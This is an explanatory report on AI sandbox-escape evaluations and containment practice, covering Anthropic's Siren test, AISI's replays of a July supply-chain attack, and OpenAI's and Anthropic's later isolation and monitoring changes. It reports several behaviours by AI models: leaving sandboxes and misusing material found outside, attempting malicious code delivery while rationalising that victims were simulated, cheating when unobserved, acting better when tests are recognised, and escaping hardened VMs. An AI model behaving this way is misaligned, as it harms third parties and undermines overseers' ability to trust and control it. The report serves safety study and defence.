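Siren, an evaluation that O'Rahilly and Kaviani published for Anthropic in November 2026, measures propensity, meaning how often a model does something it has not been told to do. SandboxEscapeBench tells an agent to escape, whereas Siren gives it a routine job in software development or operations, in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness. Something useful is placed just outside, such as a file, a credential or an imitation internet service. The prompt neither tells the agent to leave the sandbox nor permits it to.

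Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, describes 26 weakened sandboxes, including Docker containers, Linux namespaces and virtual machines. Some prompts add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. The combinations make more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model faces the same test. 杨 (2026) writes in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report, that the weak sandboxes run inside a hardened one that protects real systems if an agent gets out.

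Anthropic records whether the agent reached or tried to reach outside the sandbox, whether it used what was there, and whether that use was "misaligned", meaning that no reasonable reading of the task allowed it. An agent that looks at an outside file but doesn't use it meets only the first criterion.

The test ran six Claude models without the safeguards that accompany released products. The four newest, Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5, reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rates of misaligned use were only 0.6% to 1.6%. The rate was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. In a separate set of more than 1,800 escape scenarios, Mythos 5 used outside material 39% of the time, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

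The newer models therefore still leave the sandbox quite often when there is a way out, but they seldom misuse what they find. That is a real improvement if it holds outside the test. Leaving the sandbox still carries some risk, since an agent may read private data or text that an attacker has planted, even if it only looks around.

### What changed the results

The most effective single measure Faisal reports was describing the sandbox in the system prompt. The description named the type of sandbox and listed six rules, one of which told the model to "stop and say so when the task needs something you were not given". This made the models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. 杨 reports that how often the four newest models did this fell to about 2% or less. Since they started at 21% or higher, their rates must have fallen by around 90% or more. The 68% reduction must therefore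 have come from Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1, so the instructions apparently worked least well on a model that needed them more.

Removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 percentage points. Some prompts put the agent in full charge of its machine, or asked for an exhaustive search with a list of every place examined. Removing that text cut the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. An agent told that it has full authority over a machine could understandably misjudge where its authority ends, so part of what Siren measures is probably confusion about the rules. Operators can check their own prompts for such text.

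Giving the agent a tool for reporting sandbox weaknesses also helped, by 7 to 33 points. Without one, an agent that needs a missing file must either bypass the sandbox or give up. Several of the 2026 incidents began with tasks the agent had no permitted way to finish, so a reporting tool seems well worth providing.

Anthropic then combined the description and the reporting tool with auto mode's classifier. The models reached outside in no more than 3.7% of scenarios, and misaligned use fell to zero for five of the six models. Mythos 5 still had a rate of 0.1%, which would be one or two scenarios in 1,700.

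Siren can't support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules do more than any barrier, because all its sandboxes are deliberately weak, with no strong one for comparison. According to 杨, Anthropic warns that these measures don't replace configuring a sandbox properly and fixing its flaws. Siren's scenarios also include temptations but no attacker trying to talk the agent out of the rules, and a rule in a prompt may be less dependable against prompt injection.

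### AISI's replays of the July incident

AISI's October study is more discouraging about Mythos 5. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the most serious run from the institute's July incident. In that run, the model attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). It had described the project's real maintainer as a simulated persona. The researchers wanted to know whether better information would have stopped the model.

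1. They took the record of the run at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit malicious code, and condensed the earlier work into a summary. Harnesses routinely do this in long tasks, because the full record becomes too long for the model to read.
2. They edited the summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and that the internet was real.
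3. They either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. A simulator with no internet access invented the results of its commands, so the replays could not harm anyone.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But it still attacked when it continued the task, and did so in every sample even with all 16 edits.

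The researchers then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. AISI rightly finds this concerning, but the instruction also reduced the attack rate from 100% to 12%, which none of the factual edits had done. With only 25 samples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. This result and Siren both suggest that telling an agent what it must not do works much better than giving it facts and expecting it to draw the right conclusion. AISI notes that such an instruction would normally appear in the user's or developer's prompt, not in a summary, and that its effect might differ between the two.

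Other models had the same problem. Six of the seven in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the mismatch between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

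Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers. All of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real harm. Monitoring also has limits, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept a false claim that an action is permitted.

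### A wider comparison of models

To find out whether the July incident was a fluke, AISI put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether the model then attacked people or projects outside the exercise. The table shows how often each model reached the last stage (trying to deliver malicious code) and the main reason models gave for holding back.

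| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
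| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly decided that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly ran into difficulties. A more skilled model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might have attacked. Good behaviour that depends on a lack of skill is likely to disappear as models improve. AISI suggests that this may partly explain why attack rates rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 to the later OpenAI models.

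Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered an attack in AISI's 100 challenges, but often did in its replays. This may be because, in the replays, each model took over from Mythos 5 with an attack already under way, while in the challenges it had to come up with the attack itself. If so, an agent that inherits a bad plan may carry it out even though it would rarely have started it. AISI didn't test this explanation, but it would matter to anyone whose agents hand long tasks to one another.

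### Better behaviour, or better at recognising tests?

Models often suspect that they are in a test, and this can distort the results in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack because it expects no one to be hurt, which makes it look worse than it would be in real use. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra said that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% result is hard to interpret, and AISI left the model out of the replays. A model that realises its conduct is being tested may behave unusually well, which makes it look better than it would be in real use.

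The second possibility may explain some of the improvement in recent Claude models. In the 100 challenges, Mythos 5 suggested that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The later Claude models, the ones that seldom attacked, did so much more often. AISI says it can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

Anthropic published a separate account of the incident on the same day, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour severe. The two organisations agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. However, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says they disagree over whether newer models did better because of improved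 training or because they were aware of the test. Anthropic is more tentative about Siren. According to 杨, it thinks that training on boundaries may have helped but has not settled the cause.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), an outside writer, argues that Anthropic's safety report for Mythos 5.2 lacks an estimate of whether treating a situation as a test made the model behave better or worse, and by how much. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal state, and found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%.

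*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and used one line of text, and peralice warns that it is very tentative. It concerns cheating, not sandbox escape. Still, Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark that had exploitable flaws, though it had hardly cheated at all on most tasks designed as traps.

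Siren is a collection of traps, so the same doubt applies to its results. The older models' high rates are fairly strong evidence that they would sometimes misuse an open boundary, but the newer models' low rates are weaker evidence that they wouldn't. A convincing check would compare a model's score on Siren with its behaviour in real work, where it has less reason to suspect a trap.

### Why a low rate is not enough

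Most of these results come from companies testing their own models. Anthropic built Siren, chose the scenarios and decided what counted as misaligned use. To its credit, it published unflattering figures for Mythos 5, but nobody else has yet reported running the test. AISI is independent, but it worked closely with Anthropic on the July incident and had no access to details of how the models were trained. Both organisations have agreed to share transcripts with METR for outside review.

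Even an accurate low rate can mean many incidents. The first three break-ins Anthropic found amounted to about one in every 47,000 runs it reviewed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search, which found nothing else as serious except a fourth incident that Anthropic already knew about. Real organisations still lost data, even though such incidents occurred in a tiny fraction of runs.

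A score of zero has the same problem. If a model shows no misaligned use in 1,700 independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.18%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company whose agents met 100,000 equally tempting situations would see about 180 cases. Siren's scenarios are also not a random sample of real work, so the rate in real work could be even higher.

Even if a model rarely tests its boundary and its sandbox rarely fails, the risk of both happening together may be higher than the product of the two small probabilities, because the two protections may not fail independently. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's alignment training carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Those tasks also give an agent the most time to find a flaw in its sandbox.

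## How should cyber capability results change the choice of sandbox?

When a model gets better at hacking, its operator should strengthen the sandbox, reduce what the agent can reach, or do both. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all follow this principle, but their published guidance does not match specific test scores to kinds of sandbox. OpenAI comes closest, because it requires safeguards during development for models that reach its highest cyber threshold. Most other decisions rest on judgement, and AISI's July incident happened partly because a judgement about older models was still being applied.

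### From a test result to a decision

A cyber capability score describes a model under the conditions in which it was tested. Marchand and colleagues argue that containment assessments must consider the token budget, the number of retries and the number of agents running in parallel, because these can push a system past a capability threshold even if the model stays the same.

The choice of sandbox also depends on what the test measured. A high score on container escape is a reason to change the boundary between the agent and its host, while a high score on a simulated company network is a reason to check what the sandbox is connected to. If a model can find zero-days, installing updates promptly is no longer enough, and the sandbox needs another layer behind it.

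The operator then has to work out what the agent could reach. Anthropic calls the damage that a failure could do the "blast radius", and it held back Mythos Preview in April because it judged the blast radius too high. For the same reason, it says that companies can deploy an agent far more broadly if it only reads a database than if it changes live data. So an operator who can't improve the sandbox can still respond to a worrying result by taking away some of the agent's access.

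After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access was not enough if agents could reach shared services, cloud infrastructure or private network links that led outside.

AISI's rule considers the stakes as well as the model's capability, so the same score can justify different sandboxes. A container might be acceptable for an agent that works on public code on a spare, disconnected machine, but it would be a poor choice on a server that also holds customer records.

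Sandboxes also need some margin for skills that nobody has tested yet. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company decided in early August that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its highest cyber threshold. It began tightening Astra's sandboxes at once and confirmed the rating more than three weeks later. OpenAI's new security design also assumes that any single workload, service or machine may fail, perhaps through an unknown flaw. Planning for such failures provides a more dependable margin than adding a few points to a test score, because it still helps if the estimate of the model's skill is wrong.

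### Events that should prompt a review

Published sources give at least six reasons to reassess a sandbox. One comes from InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026), which concludes from the Trail of Bits experiment that operators should choose virtualisation software with a small attack surface and patch it quickly.

| Event | Why it matters | Who treats it as a reason to act |
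|---|---|---|
| New model | It may escape a sandbox that held the previous one | Anthropic, AISI |
| Larger token budget, more retries or more parallel agents | The same model may succeed where it used to fail | Marchand and colleagues |
| New tools or access | The agent can reach and damage more | Anthropic |
| Reduced safeguards | The sandbox has to stop actions that a filter used to block | Anthropic |
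| New flaw in the sandbox software | A boundary that was sound yesterday may be open today | Marchand and colleagues, InfoQ |
| Incident | It may reveal a route that nobody had considered | OpenAI, Anthropic, the Australian Signals Directorate |

A larger token budget is probably the easiest of these to overlook, because the model's name stays the same. It can change an agent's behaviour as well as its ability. OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work on an ExploitGym task, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox. Some budgets in those tests far exceeded what OpenAI's customers can use.

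Several of these events can happen at once. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included a new research model, had very large budgets and ran without the usual safeguards. A yearly review would be too infrequent to keep up with such changes, because models went from solving half of SandboxEscapeBench to solving all of it in under five months.

### What the companies' thresholds cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two relevant levels. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

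For cyber skills, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a broad goal.

The Critical threshold therefore applies to internal training and testing, but it sets a standard for risk without specifying a type of sandbox. OpenAI chose specific safeguards when it suspected that Astra had reached the threshold. It introduced isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and strengthened protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It also paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

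*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by 18 August OpenAI had extended its strictest controls to every cyber-related workload, whichever model it used. This was important because the threshold at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development would alone have been too high to catch the problem in July. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in breaking into Hugging Face, as High, which is below that threshold.

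The monitoring rules are more gradual. For any model at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning (training by reward on practice tasks) and all evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it monitors all use with tools, including ordinary internal work.

OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for models that the EU AI Act covers, but that framework depends on legal thresholds for the computing power used in training. The Preparedness Framework doesn't, so it is more relevant to deciding how to contain a research model.

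The changes Anthropic announced in August depend mainly on the kind of work, not on a model's test score. They apply specifically to high-risk cyber evaluations, higher-risk training environments, and outside tests of unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. With this approach, nobody has to wait for a test result before applying the controls, but it can miss a very capable model doing ordinary work, such as fixing bugs on a company server.

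In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. This check would not depend on a surprising score either. OpenAI described a full safety case, of the kind used in aviation, as something to work towards.

### What OpenAI changed

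OpenAI set out a new rule in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack: high-risk or untrusted model code must run in VM-based sandboxes. The Stack reports that OpenAI chose microVMs over containers and gVisor because each microVM has its own guest kernel.

The network changes deal more directly with the package-server route that the agents used in July. High-risk workloads now have two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and another in the surrounding cluster. OpenAI bars these workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a cached service for specific tasks. The company is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still contact.

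These measures were not enough at first. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. The September escape happened about three weeks later.

OpenAI then chose the simpler approach of ending all internet access for frontier models during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI also used a large amount of computing power to have its strongest models attack the new boundaries. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how these agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

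Those findings count against relying on a hardened virtual machine alone. The exercise was also valuable because OpenAI found the weaknesses in a planned test and not through another company's servers. The technical report had described continuous testing by AI agents as still in progress. In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, an outside firm, would use OpenAI's models to test OpenAI's defences.

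OpenAI has also changed how it stops a run. Its monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

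In November the company described an automatic version. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, training stops if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. In September, the run had continued for two and a half hours after the automatic shutdown failed. The 35 seconds do not include the time staff take to decide, and in June the staff on call decided not to stop the run at all. The rule that staff should pause unless they can rule out a real breach may therefore matter more than the faster shutdown.

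OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxed containment as the company's approach during research, but alignment tests and close monitoring when its employees use a model.

### What Anthropic changed

After its incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It moved its high-risk internal cyber sandboxes to what it calls "more robust isolation", but outsiders can learn little from that phrase about how strong the new sandboxes are. It also began having unreleased models try to escape its virtualisation software, so its engineers could fix the weaknesses the models found.

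Anthropic added a classifier that runs during tests. If it detects a model aggressively probing the environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly getting internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It can't stop behaviour it doesn't detect, but when it does detect something, the task ends automatically. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, investigated the June alert and let the run continue.

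A monitor like this is harder to use in training, because a model that loses a reward whenever the monitor catches it may learn to avoid being caught. Anthropic modified the classifier to avoid encouraging this, and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it did so. Most had resumed by the end of August, but some were still waiting for a manual review or an updated classifier.

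Anthropic had already responded to rising capability in April, when it began a company-wide security effort because Mythos-class models had increased the risk of attacks by its own models, and of outsiders stealing or misusing them. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. It had also been using its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview.

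None of this prevented the incidents Anthropic reported in July. Anthropic says the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It had recognised the new level of capability and spent heavily on responding to it, but the models were also running in environments that someone else had configured. A review prompted by a new model needs to cover every place where that model will run.

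### Testing a sandbox with the model it will hold

Testing whether a model can escape a sandbox requires running it in one that might fail to contain it. Evaluators usually place the sandbox being tested inside another one, as SandboxEscapeBench does and Anthropic advises.

The outer sandbox may have to withstand more than the test is designed to measure. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, so it built an internal version with 20 newer flaws from V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days), which the evaluators reported to V8's maintainers.

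An outer sandbox also needs to be independent of the inner one, because it adds little if the two share a service, a credential or an unpatched flaw. In July, OpenAI's network controls blocked a direct connection by an agent that had taken over its virtual machine, but the agent still got out through the package server.

Good behaviour in tests does not remove the need for a strong sandbox. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access nearby security infrastructure in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. OpenAI still kept Astra under its strictest controls, because a model with Astra's cyber skills could do great harm even if it misbehaved only occasionally.

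### A worked example

Consider a software team that runs a coding agent in an ordinary Docker container on a shared server. The container can reach public package registries and holds a token for the team's code. The team wants to replace Claude Opus 4.5 with a Mythos-class model.

The old arrangement was already weak. Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of its attempts on SandboxEscapeBench, so the team has been relying on its container having none of the weaknesses in that test. Marchand and colleagues recommend treating "plain Docker isolation" as insufficient by default for any agent. The problem is more urgent with Mythos Preview, whose results include successes against every kernel flaw in the benchmark.

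The team can begin with repairs that would help with either model. Marchand and colleagues advise tightening the container's settings to fix misconfigurations and promptly patching known flaws in the kernel and runtime. These repairs would remove the kinds of weakness that the benchmark tests for, but not unpublished flaws.

The team should therefore also change the boundary. Marchand and colleagues cite NCSC advice that a hypervisor is the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary network access and privileges. Trail of Bits goes further and would treat a capable agent as an "advanced persistent threat", a term for a skilled attacker who keeps trying. These recommendations and InfoQ's two lessons support using a microVM or a stripped-down virtual machine, with a hardened container inside, on a host that the team updates quickly. The shared server is a poor host if other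 systems there hold anything valuable.

When the team switches to a virtual machine, it should also reduce the agent's access. It could move the code token to a broker outside the sandbox and replace the public registries with a mirror. If the switch will take weeks, the team can make these changes first. It could also keep using Opus 4.5 until the switch is done, much as OpenAI paused work with Astra until the new environments were ready.

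The Anthropic guidance that applies to a team depends on which version of the model it uses. The practices for evaluators do not cover teams using Claude Fable 5, which has cyber safeguards. Partners with access to Claude Mythos 5, which runs without those safeguards, need different advice, and Anthropic said in August that it was developing practices for them.

A team with the safeguarded model could follow the evaluator practices voluntarily, but would have trouble with the most useful one, having the model attack its own sandbox. Anthropic's classifiers block offensive exploit writing, so they would probably interrupt the attempt, and the team might then mistake a blocked request for evidence that the sandbox is secure. Asking the model to review the sandbox's configuration is more likely to work, but it is a weaker test.

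Several questions have no published answer:

- No guidance gives a score at which a container becomes unacceptable, or at which a microVM does.
- SandboxEscapeBench excludes attacks on hypervisors, so it can't tell the team how well its new virtual machine would hold a Mythos-class model. Trail of Bits tested a different company's model, on one computer.
- Nobody has published a way to decide how much weaker a sandbox can be because a released model has safeguards, or because it behaved well in a test such as Siren.

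Given these gaps, the team has good reason to move to a virtual machine but cannot show that the one it picks is strong enough.

### Late results and saturated tests

Escape results are often published after people have started using a model. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Marchand and colleagues published its escape results the following March. OpenAI could respond to Astra's results within days because it ran the tests itself on an unreleased model. A team that adopts a model on its release day usually has no escape score for it. That team can sensibly do what OpenAI did in August, when it acted because it could not rule out a dangerous level of skill.

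Once a model has solved every task in a test, the test also has little room to show that a later model is stronger. Marchand and colleagues note that Cybench, an older set of hacking challenges, took about 18 months to go from roughly 10% solved to 82%, much longer than SandboxEscapeBench lasted. Developers can write harder tests, as OpenAI did when Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, but an internal test doesn't help outsiders compare models. A saturated test is still useful as a warning. If a new model can solve every task in SandboxEscapeBench, a container with any of the weaknesses it tests can't safely hold that model.

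### What stricter containment costs

Stricter containment has been expensive for the companies that adopted it. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it. In mid-August, a significant number of its Astra workloads had yet to move to the new environments. An offline sandbox also rules out some work, such as practising research on the live web.

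Anthropic points out that a tight boundary allows people to supervise an agent less, which offsets some of the burden of stricter sandboxing. It publishes a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can work without asking for approval at each step. A smaller organisation can also start with the riskiest work, as OpenAI did. OpenAI reserved its strictest controls for Astra, its cyber models and cyber-related tasks, and moved its safety and alignment research to the new environments first.
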